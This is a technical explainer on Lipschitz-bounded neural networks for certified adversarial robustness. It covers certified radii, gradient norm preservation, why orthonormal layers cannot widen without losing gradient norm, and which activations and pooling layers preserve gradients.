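# Gradient-norm-preserving layers in Lipschitz-bounded neural networks: orthogonality, rectangular layers and contraction-based alternatives

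## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee, and why does the gradient norm matter?

A Lipschitz-bounded neural network is one whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a known rate, called its Lipschitz constant, as its input changes. In image classification, a simple calculation from this constant and the network's scores for an image gives a distance within which no alteration of the image can change the predicted class. Most designs obtain the bound by limiting each layer separately. Many also require each layer to preserve the length of the gradient that training sends back through it. The guarantee does not need this extra requirement, which restricts the shape of the layers, so researchers have also built networks without it.

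The guarantee is useful because ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input, often too small to see, chosen to change the network's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, explains that such changes rarely arise by chance but take little computation to find. It also describes how the usual defences fail. Researchers show that a new method resists the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack defeats it. A proof that covers every perturbation below a stated size also covers attacks within that size that nobody has thought of yet.

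### Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and singular values

The Lipschitz constant of a function $F$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

Distances here are Euclidean (the ℓ2 norm). A function with $L \le 1$ is called 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive, because it never moves two points further apart. Papers on these networks sometimes call this the contraction property, although in analysis a strict contraction needs a constant below 1.

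The Lipschitz constant of $F$ depends on its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A small input change $\delta$ changes the output by about $J\delta$. Any matrix stretches space by fixed factors, called its singular values, along certain perpendicular directions. The largest singular value of $J$ is its spectral norm, $\|J\|$, and the Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the largest value of $\|J\|$ over all inputs. For a linear layer $x \mapsto Wx+b$, the Jacobian is $W$ everywhere, so the constant is $\|W\|$.

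### From a margin to a certified radius

A classifier computes a vector of scores $F(x)$, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Call that class $y$ and let $j$ be any rival. The gap $F_y - F_j$ is the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has $+1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap by at most

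$$\sqrt2\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The worst case behind the $\sqrt2$ is one in which the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount, $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$ each. The prediction cannot flip before some gap closes, and the runner-up's gap is the smallest. So the prediction survives every perturbation shorter than

$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

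The numerator is the margin and $r(x)$ is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a full proof and a variant that uses the last layer's weights instead of the factor $\sqrt2$.

Suppose a network with $L=1$ gives three classes the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The margin is 0.7 and the radius is $0.7/1.414 \approx 0.495$. A perturbation of length 0.4 can shrink the margin by at most 0.566, so the first class stays ahead by at least 0.134. If the same scores came from a network with $L=10$, the radius would be about 0.05. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the radius, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow tenfold.

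A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness on its own. Brau and his co-authors compare two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, which is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

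The formula also works with any upper bound on $L$ in place of the exact value. Overestimating $L$ only shrinks the certified radius, but underestimating it invalidates the certificate. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within that radius, so a network that confidently misclassifies an image may be certified to make the same mistake on nearby images.

### Certified robust accuracy and the rival methods

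To compare networks, researchers fix a radius and report certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Some papers call this provable robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the usual radii are 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.65 of a step on the usual 0–255 scale, and one of length 1 changes each by about 4.6 steps. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a common radius is 1.58.

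CRA is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a network can be stable at an image even when the formula can't certify it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 72.16% ordinary accuracy, 58.26% CRA at 36/255 and 64.12% accuracy under the strongest gradient-based attack tested. The network's true robust accuracy at that radius is between the last two figures.

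Two other families of methods also issue certificates. Formal verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as constraints for a solver. Solving these exactly is NP-complete for networks with ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative values with zero, so practical verifiers solve a relaxed problem. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any base model, but its certificate holds only with high probability and requires many forward passes, whereas a Lipschitz bound requires one. Li and his co-authors conceded in 2019 that smoothing reached much higher certified accuracy. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) declines to compare the two approaches because deterministic and probabilistic certificates are different things.

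### Why limit every layer to 1?

Everything so far assumes that someone knows $L$. For a stack of layers there is an easy upper bound. If $g$ stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and $f$ by at most $L_2$, then applying one after the other stretches them by at most $L_1L_2$. So the constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Lip}(f_k).$$

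This product is usually far larger than the true Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that when these directions are random and one singular value dominates each layer, the bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for every activation, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. This figure is idealised because real layers are not random. Overestimating the constants of individual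 layers inflates the product further. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that the sigmoid activation has constant 1/4, not 1 as earlier work listed, so each sigmoid layer counted at 1 makes the product four times larger.

The measured gap is large. In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product for a fully connected network is about 2,042, while the steepest slope observed is 18.91, a ratio of 107. For a convolutional network, the ratio is 325. Both ratios may overstate the looseness by an unknown amount, because the true steepest slope may be higher than the one observed. Training can widen the gap further. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), the upper bound for three ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs rises with a slope of 7.32 on log-log axes late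 in training, compared with 0.49 for the lower bound.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network.

Controlling the constant during training helps. Tsuzuku and his colleagues added a penalty that encourages a large margin relative to the product bound. They estimated that the product was 39.9 times the true constant for an unregularized convolutional network, and 1.42 times with the new training. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. So the looseness comes from training without regard to the bound, rather than from the product rule itself.

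If each layer's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, the product of the layer constants is at most 1 at any depth. The certified radius is then the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, with no network-wide constant to estimate. Choosing 1 loses no generality, since any function with constant $K$ is $K$ times a 1-Lipschitz function, and scaling the scores doesn't change the radius. Training still has to produce the margin, so these networks use loss functions that penalize gaps between the top scores that fall below a minimum.

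### The cost: a gradient that can only shrink

Training works by backpropagation. The algorithm starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output and multiplies it by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian in turn, from the last layer to the first. If $g$ is the gradient that arrives at a layer from above, the gradient below it is $J^\top g$, and for a 1-Lipschitz layer

$$\|J^\top g\|\;\le\;\|J\|\,\|g\|\;\le\;\|g\|.$$

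Each layer can preserve the length of the gradient or reduce it, but cannot increase it. Other layers therefore cannot make up for a reduction, as they can in an ordinary network. If each layer scales the gradient by 0.9, about 12% is left after twenty layers and half a percent after fifty. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, identified this shrinkage as the main obstacle to useful 1-Lipschitz networks, and Li and his co-authors named it gradient norm attenuation.

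Their remedy is to forbid the loss. A layer is gradient norm preserving (GNP) if $\|J^\top g\| = \|g\|$ for every vector $g$, at every input where the layer is differentiable. Since $\|J^\top g\|^2 = g^\top JJ^\top g$, this is the same as

$$JJ^\top = I.$$

For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the condition makes $J$ an orthogonal matrix. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot satisfy it. Li and colleagues also mention a looser definition, which requires a layer to preserve the norm of only those gradients that can occur. They adopt the strict definition because it guarantees that a stack of GNP layers is also GNP. If $J_1J_1^\top = I$ and $J_2J_2^\top = I$, then $(J_2J_1)(J_2J_1)^\top = J_2J_2^\top = I$.

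The first of GNP's two benefits is trainability: the layers near the input receive a gradient as large as the one at the output. Some of the evidence comes from earlier work, cited by Anil and colleagues, in which networks that started training with all singular values of their Jacobian near 1 (dynamical isometry) trained orders of magnitude faster. Anil and colleagues left the effect on their own networks to a later study. Depth can still cause problems when the gradient norm is steady. In earlier CIFAR-10 results listed by Singla and Feizi, networks built from (approximately) orthogonal convolutions had a CRA at 36/255 of 62.82% with 11 such layers and 55.74% with 41. With Singla and Feizi's changes to the last layer, the pooling and the gradient computation, CRA fell only from 66.75% to 65.51% over the same range. A vanishing gradient alone probably does not explain the deeper networks'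 lower CRA.

The other benefit concerns the certificate itself. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers has a constant of at most 1, but if its layers shrink most directions the real constant may be 0.1, and the formula then divides by a number ten times too large. In a GNP network this slack disappears. The gradient of the gap $F_y-F_j$ is $J^\top$ applied to the vector of length $\sqrt2$ from the derivation above, so its length is exactly $\sqrt2$ wherever it exists, and near the input the gap really can close at the rate that the certificate assumes. (The steepest direction may turn along the way, so the radius can still fall short of the true distance to the decision boundary.)

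Li and colleagues tested how much of the permitted slope different networks use by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real photographs and generated ones. This distance equals the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two collections, so a network that uses less than the permitted slope underestimates it. A network with orthogonal convolutions and MaxMin, an activation that sorts values in pairs and discards none, gave an estimate of 9.91, compared with 8.28 for the same network with ReLU. With MaxMin and convolutions rescaled to hold only their largest singular value at 1, the estimate was 7.39. In a classifier with such rescaled layers, many of the other singular values had fallen to zero by the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the larger classifier's CRA at 36/255 was 58.26% with orthogonal convolutions and 53.64% with rescaled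 ones. That gap can't be attributed to orthogonality alone, because the two methods also impose the constraint differently during training. The comparison between MaxMin and ReLU is a cleaner test because it changes only the activation.

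## Why must a layer that preserves every gradient have no more outputs than inputs?

A layer with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs has a Jacobian $J$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, so the $I$ in the gradient norm preserving (GNP) condition $JJ^\top = I$ is the $M \times M$ identity matrix. When $M$ is larger than $N$, no matrix $J$ satisfies this equation. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) state in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* that the condition "requires any layer to have an output dimension no higher than the input dimension".

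The proof compares ranks. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs span. The identity on $M$ dimensions has rank $M$. The Jacobian has only $N$ columns, so its rank is at most $N$, and multiplying it by another matrix cannot raise that number. Therefore

$$M=\operatorname{rank}(I)=\operatorname{rank}(JJ^\top)\le\operatorname{rank}(J)\le N.$$

This assumes nothing about how the layer computes its outputs, so no choice of activation or training method gets around it.

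Backpropagation through the layer uses $J^\top$ to turn a gradient of $M$ numbers into one of $N$ numbers. If $M>N$, the map $J^\top$ must send at least $M-N$ independent directions to zero, so a gradient along any of them becomes zero. For example, a layer with one input, two outputs and weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ turns a gradient $(g_1,g_2)$ into $(g_1-g_2)/\sqrt2$. The gradient $(1,-1)$ keeps its length of $\sqrt2$, but $(1,1)$ becomes zero. Other weights have the same problem, because weights $(a,b)$ always send the gradient $(b,-a)$ to zero.

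If every layer preserves every gradient, no layer can be wider than the one before it. A fully connected network for CIFAR-10, whose images hold 3,072 numbers, can have at most 3,072 units in any hidden layer. A network with a single input can have only one unit per layer. A convolution's inputs and outputs are counted over the whole image, so the layer can add channels only if it also lowers the resolution.

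Brau and his co-authors accept this restriction because they want the gap between any two class scores to have a gradient of length exactly 1. They get there layer by layer. Suppose that layers 1 to $L$ are all GNP, and that the rows $w_h$ and $w_k$ of the final weight matrix differ by a vector of length 1. Then the squared length of the gap's gradient is

$$(w_h-w_k)\,J_L\cdots J_1J_1^\top\cdots J_L^\top\,(w_h-w_k)^\top = 1,$$

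because a stack of GNP layers is itself GNP, which reduces the middle of the product to the identity. They present this as a sufficient condition. It guarantees a unit gradient, but it doesn't rule out that a network with wider layers could have one too.

### Row-orthonormal and column-orthonormal matrices

The Jacobian of a linear layer is its weight matrix $W$, so the GNP condition is $WW^\top=I$. A matrix that meets this condition is called row-orthonormal, because its rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A tall matrix, which has more rows than columns and belongs to a layer that widens the network, cannot be row-orthonormal, but it can be column-orthonormal ($W^\top W=I$). For a square matrix the two conditions are equivalent.

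Either condition makes all $\min(M,N)$ singular values equal to 1. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz, so the robustness certificate is valid for every shape. What changes with the shape is which lengths survive, as two identities show:

$$\|Wx\|^2=x^\top W^\top W x,\qquad \|W^\top g\|^2=g^\top WW^\top g.$$

A matrix $W$ with orthonormal columns preserves the norm of every signal $x$ going forward, so $\|Wx\| = \|x\|$, while one with orthonormal rows preserves the norm of every gradient $g$ going backward, so $\|W^\top g\| = \|g\|$.

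| Matrix | Condition it can meet | Signals going forward | Gradients going backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, $M=N$ | $WW^\top=W^\top W=I$ | All keep their length | All keep their length |
| Wide, $M<N$ | $WW^\top=I$ | None grows; $N-M$ directions become zero | All keep their length |
| Tall, $M>N$ | $W^\top W=I$ | All keep their length | None grows; $M-N$ directions become zero |

Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021) make a similar comparison for convolutions in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*. They say that a tall matrix keeps different examples apart in the forward pass, but not that it prevents vanishing gradients. The difference between wide and tall matrices remains when small numerical errors make a layer only approximately orthogonal. Under their definition of such a layer, a wide matrix keeps the squared length of every gradient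 between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ times its original value. For a tall matrix they give only the upper limit, because some gradients vanish however small $\varepsilon$ is.

These differences are easy to miss because papers often use the same word for both kinds of matrix. Achour et al. and Brau et al. call both orthogonal, while Anil et al. call both orthonormal. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use "semi-orthogonal" for both, then describe the tall case as norm-preserving and the wide case as "merely non-expansive". These labels describe the forward pass. For gradients, the labels are reversed, so the GNP condition excludes tall layers that are norm-preserving in Trockman and Kolter's sense.

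*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) wrongly cites Achour and colleagues for the statement that a convolution with more inputs than outputs is column-orthonormal. Achour and colleagues state the reverse, and the rank argument confirms it, because $W^\top W=I$ would require $W$ to have rank $N$, but it has only $M<N$ rows.

### How much of a gradient does a tall layer lose?

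The worst case is total loss, but a typical gradient fares better. Let $W$ be column-orthonormal with $M>N$, and let $u$ be a gradient of length 1 pointing in a uniformly random direction. No direction is special, so the average of $uu^\top$ is $I/M$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top u\|^2=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(WW^\top)}{M}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W)}{M}=\frac{N}{M}.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $WW^\top$ and $W^\top W$ have the same trace, and $W^\top W$ is the identity on $N$ dimensions.

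A convolution that turns three colour channels into 64 without changing the resolution therefore keeps, on average, 3/64 (4.7%) of the gradient's squared norm. The root-mean-square fraction of the norm kept is about 22%. In large layers, the fraction of the squared norm kept stays close to its average. With a 32×32 image, the output has 65,536 values and the standard deviation of that fraction is about 0.001.

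If that convolution is the first layer, losing part of the gradient doesn't slow training, because there are no weights below it. But the scores change less when the image changes, so the network uses less of the slope its certificate allows. A tall layer in the middle of the network has the same effect on the scores, and it also slows training because the layers below it receive a weaker gradient.

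The individual entries of the gradient need not get smaller. If the $M$ incoming entries are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the $N$ outgoing entries have covariance $\sigma^2W^\top W=\sigma^2I$, so each has the same variance. The vector is shorter only because it has fewer entries. *Controllable Orthogonalization in Training DNNs* (2020) makes the same assumption about gradients in a theorem on what orthogonal layers preserve, and likewise assigns different properties to tall and wide matrices. The theorem writes the condition as $WW^\top=I$ for both, but for a tall matrix it can only mean $W^\top W=I$. The certificate, however, depends on the length of the whole vector.

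An ordinary network can make up the loss by amplifying what is left. Zaeemzadeh, Rahnavard and Shah (2018), in *Norm-Preservation*, studied residual networks, in which most blocks add their input to their output. The blocks that change the number of channels don't preserve the gradient norm in general. Their remedy is to set all the nonzero singular values of a convolution in such a block to a common value $\sigma$, chosen so that the expected squared norm of the gradient stays the same:

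$$\sigma^2=\frac{\text{expected squared norm of the incoming gradient}}{\text{the part of it along directions with nonzero singular values}}.$$

For gradients in random directions this ratio is $M/N$. Going from 3 to 64 channels would need $\sigma\approx4.6$, and the layer would then stretch every distance between inputs by that factor, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot allow. Shrinking the signal by the same factor in another layer would restore the bound, but it would also shrink the gradient again. Amplification also cannot help a gradient that lies entirely in the lost directions, because the layer maps it to zero for any $\sigma$.

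The figure $N/M$ depends on the assumption that the gradient is independent of the layer. This is reasonable at the start of training, when the weights are random. Training then adjusts both the tall layer and the layers above it, which determine the gradients that reach the tall layer, so the assumption may no longer hold.

### A wider layer that loses nothing

A tall matrix $W$ with orthonormal columns preserves the norm of any gradient in its column space, the set of vectors $Wz$. If $g=Wz$, then $W^\top g=W^\top Wz=z$, which has the same norm as $g$. So whether a widening layer preserves gradient norms in a network depends on whether the gradients that reach it lie in that space.

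A tiny network from an appendix by Anil and colleagues shows that they can. It has one input, two hidden units and one output. The first weights are $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the activation is MaxMin, which puts the larger of two values first, and the last weights are again $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. An input $x$ passes through it as follows:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x,\,-x)\;\mapsto\;\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|x|,\,-|x|)\;\mapsto\;\tfrac12\big(|x|+|x|\big)=|x|.$$

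The slope of $|x|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the gradient keeps its length from output to input. Backpropagation starts with a gradient of 1, which the last layer turns into $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. MaxMin leaves this vector unchanged if $x$ is positive and swaps its entries if $x$ is negative, which gives $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Both vectors lie on the line spanned by the first layer's weights, so that layer returns 1 or −1. Yet the strict GNP condition rules out the first layer because it has two outputs and only one input.

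If the last weights are instead $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the output becomes $\tfrac12(|x|-|x|)=0$ for every $x$. The singular values are all still 1, but the gradient that reaches the first layer is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the direction that this layer sends to zero in the backward pass. Last weights of $(1,0)$ give $|x|/\sqrt2$, with a slope of magnitude about 0.71. Averaged over all last weights of length 1, the squared slope is 1/2, matching the formula $N/M$ for a layer that goes from one value to two.

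Training can in principle repair the bad case. The last layer receives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, which is not zero, so gradient descent can still turn its weights towards $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The first layer's weights can also change, because the gradient at its outputs is nonzero and vanishes only when the layer passes it back to the input.

The same uncertainty affects larger networks. Composing two row-orthonormal layers gives a row-orthonormal map, and the same holds for column-orthonormal layers, but *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* notes that a mixture of the two is generally neither. A network that widens and later narrows is such a mixture, and its slope depends on how the layers are aligned.

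A theorem by Anil and his co-authors supports allowing tall matrices. It applies to a network with a single output whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Their Theorem 2 states that each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes. For a tall matrix, this means orthonormal columns, whereas strict GNP would require orthonormal rows.

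The proof starts from the fact that no layer can lengthen the gradient. Since it has length 1 at the output and still has length 1 at the input, no layer can have shortened it either. Write a weight matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition, and let $u=U^\top g$ be the components of the arriving gradient along the layer's output directions. Then

$$\|W^\top g\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2u_j^2\quad\text{must equal}\quad\|g\|^2=\sum_j u_j^2,$$

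with $\sigma_j=0$ for the extra directions of a tall matrix. So $u_j$ is zero wherever $\sigma_j$ is below 1. The output does not respond to small changes along those directions, and the proof concludes that raising each such $\sigma_j$ to 1 leaves the output as it was.

That last step has a gap, because raising a singular value to 1 may not be a small change. Suppose $W$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, the activation takes absolute values, and the layers above output the larger of the two results. This network computes $|x_1|$, which has unit slope. Raising the 0 to 1 makes it compute $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$. At the input $(1,2)$, the output stays at 1 until the singular value reaches 0.5, then climbs to 2. Changing the later weights too would restore $|x_1|$, but the published proof replaces one matrix at a time and doesn't show that such a correction always exists. The first half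 of the argument still holds, so in any network with unit gradient, every layer, tall or not, preserves the norm of the gradients that actually reach it.

The theorem also assumes that the network already has unit gradient. Anil and colleagues add in a footnote that singular values of 1 imply gradient norm preservation, but for a tall matrix this holds only for gradients in its column space. The network that outputs zero is a counterexample to any stronger claim.

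Networks built to preserve gradients can still have gradient norms well below 1. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains networks to approximate a distance function, whose gradient should have length 1. Orthogonal matrices and sorting activations make this easy with tabular data, but on image datasets the average gradient norm hardly exceeds 0.3. The paper lists the directions lost in low-rank layers as a separate limitation, so widening layers cannot fully explain the low average.

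Strict GNP removes the uncertainty but prevents layers from widening, a restriction many designers don't accept. Brau and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues, and Trockman and Kolter, also allow layers with $M\ge N$ under the weaker contraction property, which only requires that a layer never increase distances. Such a layer's slope may be smaller than the one used to compute the certificate, but the certificate remains valid.

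## Which activations preserve the gradient norm, and what functions can they express?

A gradient norm preserving (GNP) network needs suitable activations as well as orthogonal weight matrices, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian of every activation. Common activations shrink the gradient, and Anil and colleagues proved that this severely limits what a GNP network can compute. Their Theorem 1 covers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and elementwise activations that are 1-Lipschitz and non-decreasing, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. If the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is affine.

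The proof works backwards from the output. As with Theorem 2 in the previous section, the gradient has length 1 at both ends and so has lost nothing on the way. Let $w$ be the last layer's weights, which must then have length 1, and let $s_i$ be the slope of the activation at hidden unit $i$, a number between 0 and 1. The activation changes the gradient's squared length from $\sum_i w_i^2$ to $\sum_i s_i^2w_i^2$. Nothing is lost only if

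$$\sum_i(1-s_i^2)\,w_i^2=0.$$

No term is negative, so every unit with a nonzero weight has slope 1. Such a unit adds at most a constant to its input. The activation therefore introduces no nonlinearity, and the last two linear layers merge into one. Repeating the argument down to the input leaves a single linear map.

The absolute value shows how ReLU can shrink the gradient. An unconstrained network computes $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with first-layer weights $(1,-1)$ and last-layer weights $(1,1)$. Both weight vectors have length $\sqrt2$, so dividing each by $\sqrt2$ satisfies the norm constraint, but the output becomes $|x|/2$. For any nonzero $x$, one of the two hidden units outputs zero and blocks half of the gradient's squared length. The first layer then loses half of what remains.

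Theorem 1 rules out a slope of exactly 1 but leaves open how close a ReLU network can get. Anil and colleagues measured this with pairs of probability distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1. The function that attains this distance is a cone with slope 1 everywhere, so a network whose estimate is closer to 1 approximates the cone better. With 128 inputs, ReLU networks estimated the distance as 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven, compared with 0.87 and 0.95 for MaxMin networks. With 512 inputs, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49 for ReLU, and 0.72 and 0.88 for MaxMin.

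A classifier doesn't need slope 1 everywhere, but ReLU classifiers show the same conflict between preserving gradient norm and staying nonlinear. Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with orthonormal weights and the Lipschitz constant capped at 10. The steepest slope they observed was about 8 in the ReLU network and much closer to 10 in the network with sorting activations. Tighter caps also made ReLU units positive more often. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were positive on all the training data and therefore linear on that data.

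### Activations with orthogonal Jacobians

An activation that acts on each value separately has a diagonal Jacobian, with the slopes on the diagonal. The GNP condition $JJ^\top=I$ requires every squared slope to be 1, so each slope is either 1 or −1. A continuous activation that never decreases must therefore have slope 1 throughout, which makes it a straight line. A continuous nonlinear activation must switch between increasing and decreasing somewhere, and the simplest example is the absolute value.

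The absolute value folds space along a coordinate axis. This preserves the distance between points on the same side of the fold but can bring points on opposite sides closer together. With an orthogonal matrix before the fold and another after it, the network can fold along any hyperplane.

MaxMin replaces a pair $(x,y)$ with $(\max(x,y),\min(x,y))$. Its Jacobian is the identity when $x>y$ and the matrix that swaps two entries when $x<y$, both of which are orthogonal. GroupSort extends this to groups of any size, and its Jacobian is always a permutation matrix. Larger groups add no new functions, because a stack of MaxMin layers can sort a whole group by repeatedly exchanging neighbours, with only permutation matrices as weights, but they can reduce the number of layers needed. A network that sorted each entire hidden layer scored 1.00 on every cone above, even with three layers. It was harder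 to train on real data, with a test error of 2.06% on MNIST, compared with 1.25% for MaxMin under the same orthonormal constraint.

MaxMin and the absolute value are the same operation in different coordinates. Take the orthogonal matrix

$$M=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

apply it to $(x,y)$, take the absolute value of the second entry only, and apply $M$ again:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}\mapsto\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}x+y\\x-y\end{pmatrix}\mapsto\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}x+y\\|x-y|\end{pmatrix}\mapsto\frac12\begin{pmatrix}x+y+|x-y|\\x+y-|x-y|\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\max(x,y)\\\min(x,y)\end{pmatrix}.$$

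For example, $(1,3)$ becomes $(4,-2)/\sqrt2$, then $(4,2)/\sqrt2$, then $(3,1)$. Papers usually call $M$ a rotation, but it is strictly a reflection because its determinant is −1. The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb $M$ without exceeding spectral norm 1. The small MaxMin network for $|x|$ from the previous section gives the reverse conversion.

This version, from *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023), needs one entry that the activation leaves unchanged. Anil and colleagues instead apply the absolute value to both entries and add a large constant $B$ to the first so that it stays positive, which works only for bounded inputs. Their printed formula then subtracts $\sqrt2B$ from the first output, but it should subtract $B/\sqrt2$ from both outputs.

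Householder activations, which Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, introduced, let training choose the direction of the fold. For a vector $v$ of length 1,

$$\sigma_v(z)=\begin{cases}z&\text{if }v^\top z>0,\\(I-2vv^\top)z&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The matrix $I-2vv^\top$ reflects space across the hyperplane $v^\top z=0$. It is orthogonal, so the Jacobian of $\sigma_v$ is orthogonal on both sides of the hyperplane. The reflection fixes every point on the hyperplane, so $\sigma_v$ is continuous. With $v=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the reflection swaps two entries, and $\sigma_v$ is MaxMin. In practice, Singla and colleagues split the channels into pairs and learn one angle per pair, starting from the angle that gives MaxMin.

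They also proved that every bend in a continuous piecewise linear GNP function is a fold. Suppose the function equals $Q_1z$ on one side of a hyperplane through the origin and $Q_2z$ on the other, for different square orthogonal matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The two must agree on the hyperplane, so $Q_1^\top Q_2$ fixes every point on it. The only orthogonal matrices that do this are the identity and the reflection across the hyperplane. Since $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ, $Q_1^\top Q_2$ must be the reflection, which gives $Q_2=Q_1(I-2vv^\top)$, where $v$ is the hyperplane's unit normal.

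LipNeXt, a recent 1-Lipschitz architecture without convolutions, uses an activation called β-Abs. It takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so its Jacobian is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. When β is one half, β-Abs is equivalent to MaxMin up to the matrix $M$ and the order of the channels. Prach and Lampert note that two-dimensional Householder activations are also equivalent to MaxMin with a rotation before and after it. In networks whose weights can absorb the rotations, the choice among these activations affects the computation required and the ease of training, but not the set of functions the network can express.

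### Pooling, normalization and attention

The same Jacobian test applies to the other fixed layers of an image classifier.

| Layer | Gradient of one output | Property in the ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling, separate windows | One entry of 1, the rest 0 | GNP |
| Max-pooling, overlapping windows | As above, but several outputs can share the same entry | Neither GNP nor 1-Lipschitz |
| ℓ2 pooling, separate windows | The window's values divided by their norm | GNP, except where a window is all zeros |
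| Average pooling, separate windows of $k$ values | $k$ entries of $1/k$ | 1-Lipschitz; GNP after multiplication by $\sqrt k$ |
| Batch normalization, after training | One entry, the channel's scale factor | Neither in general |
| Dot-product attention | Can be arbitrarily long | Neither |

Max-pooling outputs the largest value in each window, so each row of its Jacobian contains a single 1. If the windows don't overlap, the 1s fall in different columns, so the rows are orthonormal, $JJ^\top=I$, and gradients keep their norm as they pass backward through the layer. Anil and colleagues wrote that max-pooling in a small convolutional network "prevents norm preservation", which is true of the forward signal because pooling discards all but one value per window.

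Max pooling with overlapping windows is not even 1-Lipschitz. If two windows cover $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_2,x_3)$, and $x_2$ is the largest of the three, both outputs equal $x_2$. A small change in $x_2$ then appears in both outputs, so the layer stretches it by $\sqrt2$. With 3×3 windows placed two pixels apart, one value can be the maximum of four windows, and the factor is 2.

ℓ2 pooling outputs the Euclidean norm of each window. The gradient of a norm has length 1 wherever the norm is nonzero, so separate windows again give orthonormal rows. An average over a 2×2 window has a gradient of length 1/2, which shrinks every backpropagated gradient by half unless the designer multiplies the output by 2.

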